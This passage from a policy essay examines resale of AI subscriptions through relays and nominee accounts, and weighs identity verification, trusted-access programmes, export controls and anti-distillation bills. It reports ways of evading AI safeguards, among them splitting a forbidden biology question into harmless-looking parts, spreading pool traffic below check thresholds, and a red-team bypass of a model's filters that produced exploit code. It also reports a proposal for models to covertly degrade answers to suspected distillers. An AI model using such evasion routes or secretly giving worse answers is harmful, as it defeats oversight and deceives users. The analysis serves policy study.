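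This trade exposes some people who never agreed to any part of it. Alibaba's first pool sent its traffic through residential proxies. The FBI (2026) warns that many people do not realise others can use their internet connection in this way. Some proxy companies pay app developers to include proxy software, which users accept in the terms and conditions when they install the app. Other devices join a proxy network without their owners' consent. A family's internet address can then appear in the records of an account they know nothing about.

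### Holders of stolen cards and keys

Anthropic says that relays serving Chinese laboratories use both stolen payment cards and API keys that belong to legitimate companies. A cardholder who notices the charge can usually dispute it, but a company whose key was stolen may face a large bill for usage that looks like its own.

A stolen key may harm its owner beyond the bill. In a case that did not involve a relay, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations and broke into a French retail chain. The AI requests behind those attacks would have appeared to come from the key's owner.

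These harms have little to do with cheap subscriptions. An operator who legitimately pays $200 for a Claude plan and resells its capacity costs Anthropic money, but no cardholder loses anything. If providers ended flat pricing while demand for cheap access remained, some resellers might switch from paid subscriptions to stolen keys. That would reduce providers' losses on subscriptions but increase theft. Nobody has measured how many resellers would switch.

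### Paying customers

A relay's customers risk weaker models, inflated bills and exposed code. The trade also harms honest subscribers through tighter limits, identity checks and mistaken bans. Resale was only one of Anthropic's reasons for its weekly limit, so it is unclear how much more generous the plans could be without resellers.

In their September advisory, the American agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that this could also harm customers who are wrongly suspected, because they would receive worse answers and have no way to know.

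Pooling makes such mistakes more likely, because a distiller and a programmer with a broken test may be using the same account. If the provider alters every answer sent to that account, the programmer gets faulty code from the real model and will probably conclude that the relay secretly switched to a cheaper one.

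## Should frontier models be limited to verified users?

Many harms of resale are hard to stop because the provider does not know who is using an account. Verified access limits some or all of a model's capabilities to people whose identity or institution the provider has checked.

Proposals to verify the users of AI models borrow from banks' identity checks, which were first suggested for computing providers. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government make companies that rent out computing power identify their customers, in the hope of getting early warning of dangerous advances and closing gaps in export controls. Few customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, whereas a popular chatbot has many millions of users. Two later works, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and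 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), still proposed bank-style checks for people who want to use models' dual-use capabilities, meaning those that serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

The case for verified access needs five premises:

1. Some capabilities are dangerous enough that it matters who uses them.
2. Knowing a user's identity deters misuse or helps to stop it.
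3. Providers can check identity reliably at a bearable cost.
4. The people whom the checks exclude or expose lose less than others gain.
5. People who are refused cannot easily get the same capability elsewhere.

All five may be true of help with virology but not of help with an essay, so each capability needs its own argument.

### Capabilities that depend on who is asking

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a filter that reads only the text of a request must sometimes fail. Its example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer needs to know this, and so does anyone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Blocking the question obstructs vaccine research, but allowing such questions lets an attacker split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones and combine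 the answers.

Anthropic reported real cases of this kind in September 2026. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's biology filter let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that no filter can be used to determine intent reliably in such technical work. It now considers trusted-user programmes "the only safe way" to offer frontier biological capabilities, and wants to use "account and institutional signals" to identify legitimate users.

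In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an essay that divides the reasoning behind KYC into eight premises and disputes most of them for AI. Its main example is a law that would make AI companies track customers who do "cyber-related" work. Security testing, research on software flaws and routine patching could all qualify. A company that could be penalised for missing a dangerous customer would flag every borderline case, and some firms would give up security work to avoid the scrutiny.

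This is a good objection to a vague rule about cybersecurity, but it is weaker in biology, where experts already grade pathogens by the precautions they require. Chemistry has similar lists, and Wybitul notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers both weapons and their ingredients. But Wybitul concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless research also needs.

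The Cato essay also objects that governments have not properly tested the alternatives, such as heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practices. Testing them first is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but waiting for the results would be reckless if the crime were an engineered pandemic. Heavier penalties also do little to deter someone who expects to stay anonymous.

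### What a provider gains from knowing the user

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that identity checks discourage attackers and make bans last, because a banned person has to get past the check again. By contrast, the operator of the life-science platform described earlier returned within days of a ban. Information about an institution can also help. In the same case, Anthropic investigated further partly because the grant application named a military research institute.

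Verifying users also helps with investigating misuse afterwards. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), if a provider ties its logs to verified customers, a regulator can follow up a particular use even if the provider never judged it suspicious. But the logs may be deleted too soon. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google's standard period is 90 days, while American banks must keep comparable records for five years. An investigator who arrives six months later could find the customer's name but none of the prompts.

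The Cato essay's best objection is that KYC will "filter for candor, more so than criminality". In its example, two people type the same request, to map a network's exposed services. One is testing a rural hospital's defences and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. If the provider asks them why, the tester will tell the truth and the criminal will claim to be a tester.

A provider can answer this by asking for evidence that the applicant can't easily make up, such as confirmation from the hospital. Wybitul would require a government biosafety certificate for the riskiest biology. Such checks should work fairly well against a lone criminal, but much less well against a state programme. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and a certificate might only have confirmed that. They may not even have known what their work was for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat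 programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. To exclude a programme like that, a provider would have to decide which institutions and governments to trust, and checking passports would be little help.

### What identity checks have achieved in banking

Banks' decades of experience with KYC are not encouraging. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, though they did find that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that a study by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, found that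 countries with strong compliance did not necessarily have less illegal activity.

The Cato essay gives a harsher figure, saying that American financial institutions spent $59 billion on compliance in a single year and filed 28 million reports, which led to only 275 investigations by the IRS, the US tax agency. The 275 is an estimate from Anthony (2026), *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*. Anthony had no total number of investigations for 2025, so he averaged earlier years to get 2,631. The 275 is about 10.5% of that, apparently the midpoint between the shares of investigations he cites as beginning with a report of suspicious activity (11.7%) and with a report of a large cash transaction (9.2%). But in the IRS (2026) figures, 11.7% is the share for bank filings of all kinds, which would make about 308 investigations. Neither number includes cases that the FBI or other agencies opened.

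The IRS emphasises that its investigators searched bank filings in 94% of their cases, and that almost 89% of investigations had a filing linked to the main suspect. It also reports a 98% conviction rate in cases that used the filings, but gives no rate for cases that did not. Judging by these figures, bank filings seem to be useful often once someone is under suspicion, but seldom the reason for the suspicion.

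A record of the culprit's name would be valuable against fraud or hacking, where the police can still catch the offender and sometimes recover the money. It would be worth much less after the release of a dangerous virus. Such a record therefore helps least with the harms that best support the first premise. To prevent those harms, verification has to keep the wrong person out or deter them from trying.

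Banking rules are an imperfect guide because much of their burden comes from reporting to the government. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million reports of cash transactions in ten years, and the US government's auditor, GAO, has suggested ways to reduce the number that nobody uses. An AI company could check a virologist's credentials without sending the government a report. But it could also repeat the mistake of TD Bank, whose programme, The Regulatory Review notes, remained adequate on paper while the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over a decade. The bank pleaded guilty in 2024.

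### The price of a reliable check

Wybitul estimates that a basic check through an existing identity service would cost a one-time fee of under $2 per user. A provider with 100 million users would therefore pay at most $200 million to check everyone, which the largest AI companies could afford. The estimate doesn't include the cost of appeals, repeat checks or staff to investigate suspicious accounts.

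Those continuing tasks make up much of what banks spend on compliance. Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) estimates that financial institutions worldwide spent $206 billion on compliance in 2023. At 11 American banks that GAO examined, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of compliance costs on average. Compliance took a larger share of operating expenses at small banks, about 2% at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, expects something similar in AI, saying that only the biggest companies could afford to verify everyone.

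The larger problem is that a broker can easily pass a basic ID check by using a nominee. Wybitul expects such checks to provide little more than a deterrent and a record for later investigations. Requiring a biosafety certificate would be harder to get around, because a broker cannot find certificate holders by recruiting villagers. A holder could still lend out an account, so *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better access to AI, suggests that providers revalidate users regularly. For the riskiest models, it would allow access only from secured terminals inside controlled facilities.

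A provider might manage this for a few thousand specialists, but with 100 million subscribers it would have to settle for the sort of check that nominees already pass.

### Privacy, speech and exclusion

Wybitul points out that if a model already refuses a question, letting people verify their identity to get an answer leaves nobody worse off, since anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal as before. Honest users lose out only when a provider starts requiring a check for something that used to be available without one.

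Even then, the loss may be small. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, not much more than the roughly 0.5% that one existing safety filter wrongly refuses. But the rule would affect a larger share of users. If questions about pathogens were spread evenly, someone who asked 100 questions would have a 57% chance of facing the check at least once. The pathogen questions are presumably concentrated among biologists and students, so the true share of users affected is lower than 57%, but probably well above 0.85%.

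Checking every user would do far more harm. About 2.6 million adult US citizens have no government photo ID, according to EFF, and another 34.5 million adults have no driving licence or state ID with their current name and address. Face-scanning software can also fail people with facial differences or limited mobility. Providers may also drop customers simply because they are inconvenient. The Regulatory Review cites research by George Pavlidis on how rigid rules lead banks to close the accounts of higher-risk clients and to burden non-profit organisations. An AI company has even less reason than a bank to spend an hour investigating a subscriber who pays $20 a month.

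Even people who have identity documents may have good reasons not to show them. Fight for the Future (2026), an American campaign group, warns that people will censor themselves if everything they read or write online is tied to their government ID. It adds that chatbots are starting to replace search engines. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, so a chat log with a name attached could reveal more than most bank statements.

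Identity documents can also be stolen. A breach at the chat platform Discord in October 2025 exposed about 70,000 government IDs, and a victim cannot change a face or a date of birth as easily as a password. Anthropic leaves its users' documents with Persona instead of keeping a second copy, but Persona's copy could still be stolen. Some users distrust Persona because the venture capital firm Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both companies. Persona's chief operating officer says Thiel has no role in running it, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

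A provider can reduce these risks by collecting less data, deleting it sooner and storing names separately from prompts. Wybitul recommends privacy-preserving tools for reviewing logs. But the second premise depends on linking a name to what that person did, so a provider that separates the two completely gains little from checking identities. It could allow staff to link them only after a serious warning, though users would have to trust it to follow that rule.

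#### The constitutional argument

In the United States, part of this dispute is about the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. It does not stop Anthropic from choosing to ask users for a passport, so the constitutional objections apply to laws that would require identity checks.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, including a machine. EFF made a similar point in a court case about the chatbot company Character Technologies. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, replies that a chatbot answers one user at a time and so is not a "modern public square" like social media. Thayer thinks lawmakers can therefore require accounts and age checks.

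Both sides cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Thayer believes the decision weakens the case against regulating chatbots. EFF (2026) replies that it does not approve checks on material that is legal for both adults and minors. If EFF is right, a law requiring ID for all chatbot use would be hard to defend, because most of what people ask is lawful at any age. A law requiring ID only for detailed help with dangerous pathogens would burden much less speech and have a stronger purpose, although the information might still be lawful to publish.

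### Open-weight models as substitutes

An identity check achieves little if people who fail it can use an equally good model elsewhere. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware without an account. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

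If those gaps persist, an identity check only delays access. A capability that a closed model gains in December would be available without an account by March, or by early summer if it involves hacking. Neither estimate covers virology, where the delay could be longer or shorter.

Delay helps most when defenders can use the time. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes giving cyber defenders greater access than attackers. In six months, a software company could find and fix many of the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit. In biology, defenders would need to develop vaccines, treatments or better detection, most of which take longer than six months.

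Anthropic's cases show that users already substitute other models for Claude, and not only open-weight ones. The life-science platform had a competitor's model as its fallback. A researcher linked to the Chinese military ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software for attacking air defences. If one provider introduces strict checks and its competitors do not, the customers it turns away may go to those competitors.

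Yet these people went to considerable trouble to use Claude when they had alternatives, so they presumably thought it was better. The researcher who reached Claude through a rented American server was working on bird flu, and had to use two of Anthropic's weaker models because the company's filters had blocked access to the stronger ones. That helps explain why Claude's help was mainly clerical. The filters did not stop the research, but they do seem to have prevented the researcher from getting the best help.

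Driving people away also makes them harder to monitor. The Cato essay warns that security researchers who dislike being logged will turn to foreign and open-weight tools that no American company can observe. The same applies to dangerous users. Anthropic could report on the bird flu project only because the researcher was using its models.

### Four users

A student without a passport can pass Anthropic's check with a driving licence or a national identity card. The check does not accept university cards or, according to Help Net Security, temporary paper IDs. Requiring every user to verify would deny students with none of the accepted documents help with essays, programming and mathematics, without making anyone safer. In *When No ID Means No Internet*, York and Lalwani (2026) argue that debates about age checks, usually framed as privacy against safety, overlook people who cannot verify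 at all. If the check covered only advanced virology, most students would never have to verify. A biology student who did, but had no accepted ID, could ask their university to vouch for the work, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who face such obstacles.

Some dissidents have valid passports but may be afraid to use them for an identity check. In China and Russia, Anthropic's regional rules already forbid access, and the usual way around them is a relay whose operator can read everything. Elsewhere, a universal check would create a record that a hostile government might demand or steal. But dissidents could benefit from checks on other users, some of whom have built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents, according to Anthropic's September report. If checks applied only to hazardous capabilities, a dissident could still translate a leaflet anonymously, but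 the checks would probably miss the people building surveillance systems, since much of their work looks like ordinary programming.

Security researchers probably have the most to gain from verification, because safety filters refuse many requests that their job requires, and a verified researcher could get answers to them. Under the scheme in *Asymmetry by Design*, a researcher would apply, explain the intended use and receive access after a background check, perhaps only until the project was finished. Someone at a large security firm could do this easily. An independent researcher might offer a record of rewards from companies for reporting flaws, but such a record doesn't prove good intent. In one of Anthropic's cases, a member of an extortion group claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the group had broken into. Applying also carries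 a risk, because a description of the work could reveal clients' unrepaired weaknesses to anyone who broke into the provider's files.

A company with foreign owners has a different problem, because proving its identity can get it excluded. The Shanghai-controlled software firm in Dubai from the earlier example could give Anthropic accurate documents about every shareholder and be refused because of what they show. The firm may only want help with accounting software, which the first premise gives no reason to refuse, so the case against it has to rest on Anthropic's fears about distillation and Chinese legal powers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that a small group is settling such questions of access in the name of national security, on terms that outsiders cannot see. The firm would at least be better off with a published rule and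 a way to appeal.

### Checks for everyone, or for certain capabilities?

The argument does not support checking everyone. Most uses of a chatbot do not meet its first premise, because public safety does not depend on who wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. A universal check would also have to be cheap, and therefore weak, and it would put the largest number of people at risk of being excluded or having their documents stolen. It would not end resale either, because verifying an account costs a reseller very little.

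The best reason to extend identity checks beyond dangerous topics is distillation, which can pass dangerous abilities to another model through harmless-looking exchanges. Checking only users who ask about virology would miss it. But distillation takes an enormous number of requests, so a provider could investigate accounts with unusually heavy or coordinated use without asking students or dissidents for identification.

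The argument is much stronger for certain capabilities. Advanced biology satisfies the first premise most clearly, and its legitimate users are few enough, and often well enough documented, for a demanding check. The fifth premise is the weakest here, because nobody has shown how far open-weight models lag behind in biology. In cybersecurity, the measured lag is long enough to be useful, but there are many more legitimate users, and attack is harder to distinguish from defence.

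Critics and supporters disagree less than it first appears. The Cato essay accepts KYC when a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Financial regulators are also moving away from uniform checks. The Financial Action Task Force recommends matching the strictness of checks to the level of risk, and in April 2026 the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau proposed judging banks more by results than by procedures.

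These restrictions should also expire. Once anyone can download a model that does the same thing equally well, the identity check no longer keeps determined people from getting the capability, but honest users still have to hand over their documents. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind frontier models, so a provider would have to review its list of restricted capabilities several times a year.

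## Policy options for verified access

One person may open a resold account, another may pay for it, and a third may use it. Most identity checks identify only the person who opened it. Proposals for verified access differ in which of these people they identify, how they would affect a pool of nominee accounts, how much they would burden honest users, and what legal force they had in December 2026. Metering subscriptions would make resale less profitable without identifying anyone.

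### Checking every paying user

Anthropic checks selected accounts, so a pool operator needs verified identities only for those. Checking every paying subscriber would require a verified identity for every account, but it would still identify only the person who opened it. The operator could also afford the extra expense. At the storefront price of $20 each, verifying 100 accounts costs $2,000, while 100 fully used $200 Claude plans resold at 10% of the API list price bring in $80,000 a month.

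A limit on how many accounts one person may hold would do more. Suppose the limit is one, and pooled accounts last ten days on average. An operator would then need 300 new people a month to maintain a pool of 100 accounts, because each ban applies to the nominee as well as to the login. Azwa, the Indonesian student who recruited other nominees, found about 20 in all. The operator would need 15 recruiters who each found that many new people every month.

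A provider could also require the name on the payment card to match the account holder's identity document. The brokers who gave a nominee somebody else's card would then need a card in the nominee's name. This would work only where the card issuer confirms the cardholder's name, and it would turn away people whose parents or employers pay for their subscriptions.

Requiring identity checks only for paying users is less restrictive than requiring them for everybody, since a student without an accepted document could keep using the free version. Every paying customer would still need a document and a face scan. Companies can generally require this by contract, though privacy law limits how they do it. Illinois, for instance, requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face.

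### Trusted access to dangerous capabilities

Trusted-access programmes require stronger evidence from far fewer people. Anthropic's most restrictive one is Project Glasswing, for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms in June 2026. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

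OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could join by verifying their identity with the company, and businesses could apply on behalf of a whole team. Members met fewer refusals when they looked for security flaws, but the programme still forbade malware, data theft and unauthorised testing. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program invited professionals who research software flaws or carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system.

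In biology, the companies have dealt mostly with institutions. OpenAI's special-access programme, launched with GPT-5 in 2025, offered a less restricted model to life-science customers who passed a review of their work and biosecurity. Anthropic has exempted vetted customers from its biology filters.

Honest security specialists have good reason to apply for verified access, because Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filters have little effect on people who never ask about security.

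Pool operators would struggle to get into trusted access programmes, because a villager's genuine identity card doesn't prove that the applicant belongs to a hospital's security team. But most of the relay trade would continue, because developers in Shanghai buy Claude for ordinary programming, which trusted access leaves open to everyone.

The programmes are also better at identifying an organisation than at identifying the person using the model. An approved company has to control which employees use the model, and an intruder can steal its credentials. In the case Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, the attackers took AI keys from the companies that supplied the victims' business software, so a hospital could pass every check and still have its access stolen from a supplier.

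### Repeated checks during use

A provider could ask for a new selfie every week instead of once. The reseller would then have to keep finding the nominee, which would be harder than paying her.

Suppose a reseller buys a $200 Claude plan, sells its whole allowance at 10% of list price, and pays a broker $20 for each successful identity check. Over four weeks, the plan brings in $747. With one check at the start, the reseller's profit is $527. With four weekly checks, the profit falls only to $467 if the nominee always turns up.

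If she turns up half the time, and the provider closes the account the first time she doesn't, the account lasts 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 weeks on average. It then brings in $350. The plan and the checks cost $237.50, which leaves $112.50, a fall of almost 80%. A reseller charging 5% of list price would lose money.

Brokers would adapt by keeping nominees on call, which is easier when a rental lets the original account holder keep using the account. A nominee in Surabaya may be able to complete a check on her own phone while a relay in Shenzhen uses the account. The provider could require a selfie from the device that sends the requests, but servers have no cameras, so this would also block the many honest programmers who run coding agents on them.

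Weekly selfies would inconvenience legitimate users. For example, a programmer's overnight job could stop until they supplied a photograph. Checking only the busiest accounts would spare most people, but an operator could spread a pool's traffic so that no account reaches the level that triggers a check. The Cato Institute essay describes bank customers who similarly split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. The operator would at least have to pay for more subscriptions, since each one would carry less traffic.

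No provider has announced weekly selfies, though Anthropic may already check some people more than once.

### Duties on clouds and authorised resellers

Cloud companies and approved aggregators know more about their customers' identities than the model's developer does. A developer can require them by contract to identify those customers and investigate suspicious ones. OpenAI's review of routers and gateways, which began in November 2026, is a step in this direction. These checks cover the business that pays, but they cover the actual user only if that business also keeps track of its own customers.

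They would hurt relays that depend on enterprise contracts or cloud credits, like the service Okta found. They would not affect relays built on consumer subscriptions, which have no contract with a cloud company.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The rule would have covered free trials and required companies to record customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

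The department had not finalised the proposal when, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, and the plan stalled. It would have done little about pooled subscriptions anyway, because it applied to services on which customers run software they choose, a description that fits a rented server better than a Claude plan.

#### Renting chips and renting models

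The US government has since used export controls to address a related problem. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an October 2023 rule barred exports of chips "for an entity" based in China but did not make clear whether that covered rented computing power.

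A new US rule applies from 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires an export licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule is therefore aimed at companies that train or run large models, not freelancers.

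The rule extends a chip exporter's duty to know its customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control them. If a data centre refuses to supply enough information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries that train or provide models for restricted companies.

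A model developer could copy this arrangement by refusing to supply any reseller that won't show how it checks its customers. This would work with a company like OpenRouter, which needs the developer's approval, but not with a transfer station, which resells access without seeking approval.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use of controlled technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) described it as a proposal in mid-November. The department had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, and had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export. The new rule covers much of the same activity without the bill's authority, so it is more open to challenge. Both the bill and the rule concern rented computing power, and neither requires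 Anthropic to find out who is using Claude Code.

### Sharing fraud signals

When Anthropic bans a pool, the operator may have accounts at OpenAI that use the same proxies and payment cards. The companies could find such accounts sooner by exchanging evidence. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists signals that a Washington think tank has suggested they share: details of suspicious accounts, source networks, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without revealing its text to each other.

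Signals such as a shared payment card or server link accounts to one another without naming the user. They would help most against operators who reuse cards and servers, but an operator could respond by paying for a separate set for each provider.

The companies' mistakes would harm honest users. In the earlier hypothetical example, more than half of the accounts that a very accurate detector flagged belonged to innocent people. If the provider shared its list and its rivals acted on it without checking, thousands of people could lose access to several services because of a single error. The companies would do better to share technical evidence than lists of banned people, and to decide for themselves about each account.

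#### The antitrust question

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and lawyers at the AI companies worry that exchanging information could break it. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

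The fear of antitrust liability may be greater than the legal risk. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* predicts that narrow sharing of security information would survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But each case needs its own analysis, and cautious lawyers slow that down. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024.

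Agreements between companies on what to sell and when are legally riskier. Suppose Anthropic gives a new model only to trusted partners for three months, so that distillers cannot copy it. The delay achieves little if OpenAI releases a comparable model to the public in the meantime. If the two companies agree to wait together, a court might see that as competitors restricting supply, which can be illegal whatever their motive.

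The US government has resolved similar antitrust uncertainty before. In 2014 the antitrust authorities declared that sharing information about cyberattacks was generally acceptable, and in 2015 Congress wrote the protection into law. On 23 July 2026 two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). It would protect sharing, assistance and coordinated delays aimed at listed AI dangers. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers, and notify the Justice Department before agreeing to a delay.

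The Just Security article supports the bill, though its writers drafted an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors. The bill would help only partly with resale, because it covers theft and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. It probably wouldn't cover a reseller who serves 200 freelancers, so companies sharing evidence about that reseller would have to rely on existing law.

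### Laws against distillation

Concern about distillation drives most of the pressure for new American law, and the proposals target the laboratories that copy models. In its memo of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers to account, but it did not tell companies to identify their customers.

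The main House bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had carried out "model extraction attacks" and to identify "fraudulent account network providers". The second phrase might well cover account merchants and relay operators who supply the laboratories.

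The organisations would go on a public list. A committee of officials could then vote to add them to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The president could also freeze their assets. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes the Senate's BLADE Act as directing the Commerce and Treasury departments to impose export controls and sanctions on the listed organisations, which would leave less room for discretion. Just Security prefers discretion because it lets a president offer to withhold a penalty in return for better behaviour.

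Past listings suggest that the Entity List alone won't stop distillation. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, yet Anthropic named both in its September 2026 report. The list restricts a company's purchases of chips and other technology, but a laboratory reaches Claude through accounts in other people's names. Hansen (2026) supports H.R. 8283 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* but concedes that companies can get round such sanctions by opening new accounts.

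Freezing assets would deter a large company with foreign customers and bank accounts much more than a three-person reseller in Shenzhen that takes payment through WeChat and can reopen under another name the same day.

The penalties would also affect honest businesses. American cloud companies and API intermediaries would have to screen customers for links to the listed laboratories. American firms that built products on those laboratories' open-weight models would face awkward legal questions. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the aim of H.R. 8283 but wants it changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

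H.R. 8283 had still not passed in mid-November. Lawmakers were circulating parts of the BLADE Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which could give it a route into law, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

#### Voluntary standards

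The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, is milder. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by foreign adversaries. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open-weight models improve.

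Johnson mentions resold accounts among the distillers' methods, so the guidance might include advice on verifying customers. It would be voluntary and might take a long time. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would have 180 days to begin talking to industry and a year to publish the standards once they were finished, but no deadline for finishing them. The bill went to the House science committee.

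### Customer identification in broader AI laws

The broader American proposals on AI safety focus on the models and their developers. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot require customer identification. The lawyer Jonathan Tam groups it with the administration's other industry-led safeguards. The mandatory duties he describes in state law concern safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection.

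Bills in Congress follow the same pattern. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk assessments and hire licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic's own draft bill would let a judge halt a model that posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

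None of the main duties in these proposals requires companies to identify their customers. An auditor might criticise a company for weak identity checks, and a developer's safety plan might promise stronger ones, but either way the company would choose the method. The chip rule of November 2026 comes closest to a customer-identification law, but it applies to data centres.

### The export controls of June 2026

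For 18 days in June 2026, American law restricted access to a model based on users' nationality. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

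Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to establish its users' nationality immediately. Even checking every subscriber's documents might not have been enough, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually do not show citizenship.

Business customers posed a further problem. If an American bank had connected Fable to its internal software, Anthropic might know the bank well without knowing the nationality of the employees who used Fable. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that could call the models and to work out which foreign staff could reach them, directly or indirectly. The bank would in effect have had to verify users for Anthropic.

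#### How access returned

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If that is right, the order denied foreigners help that they could get from a Chinese model.

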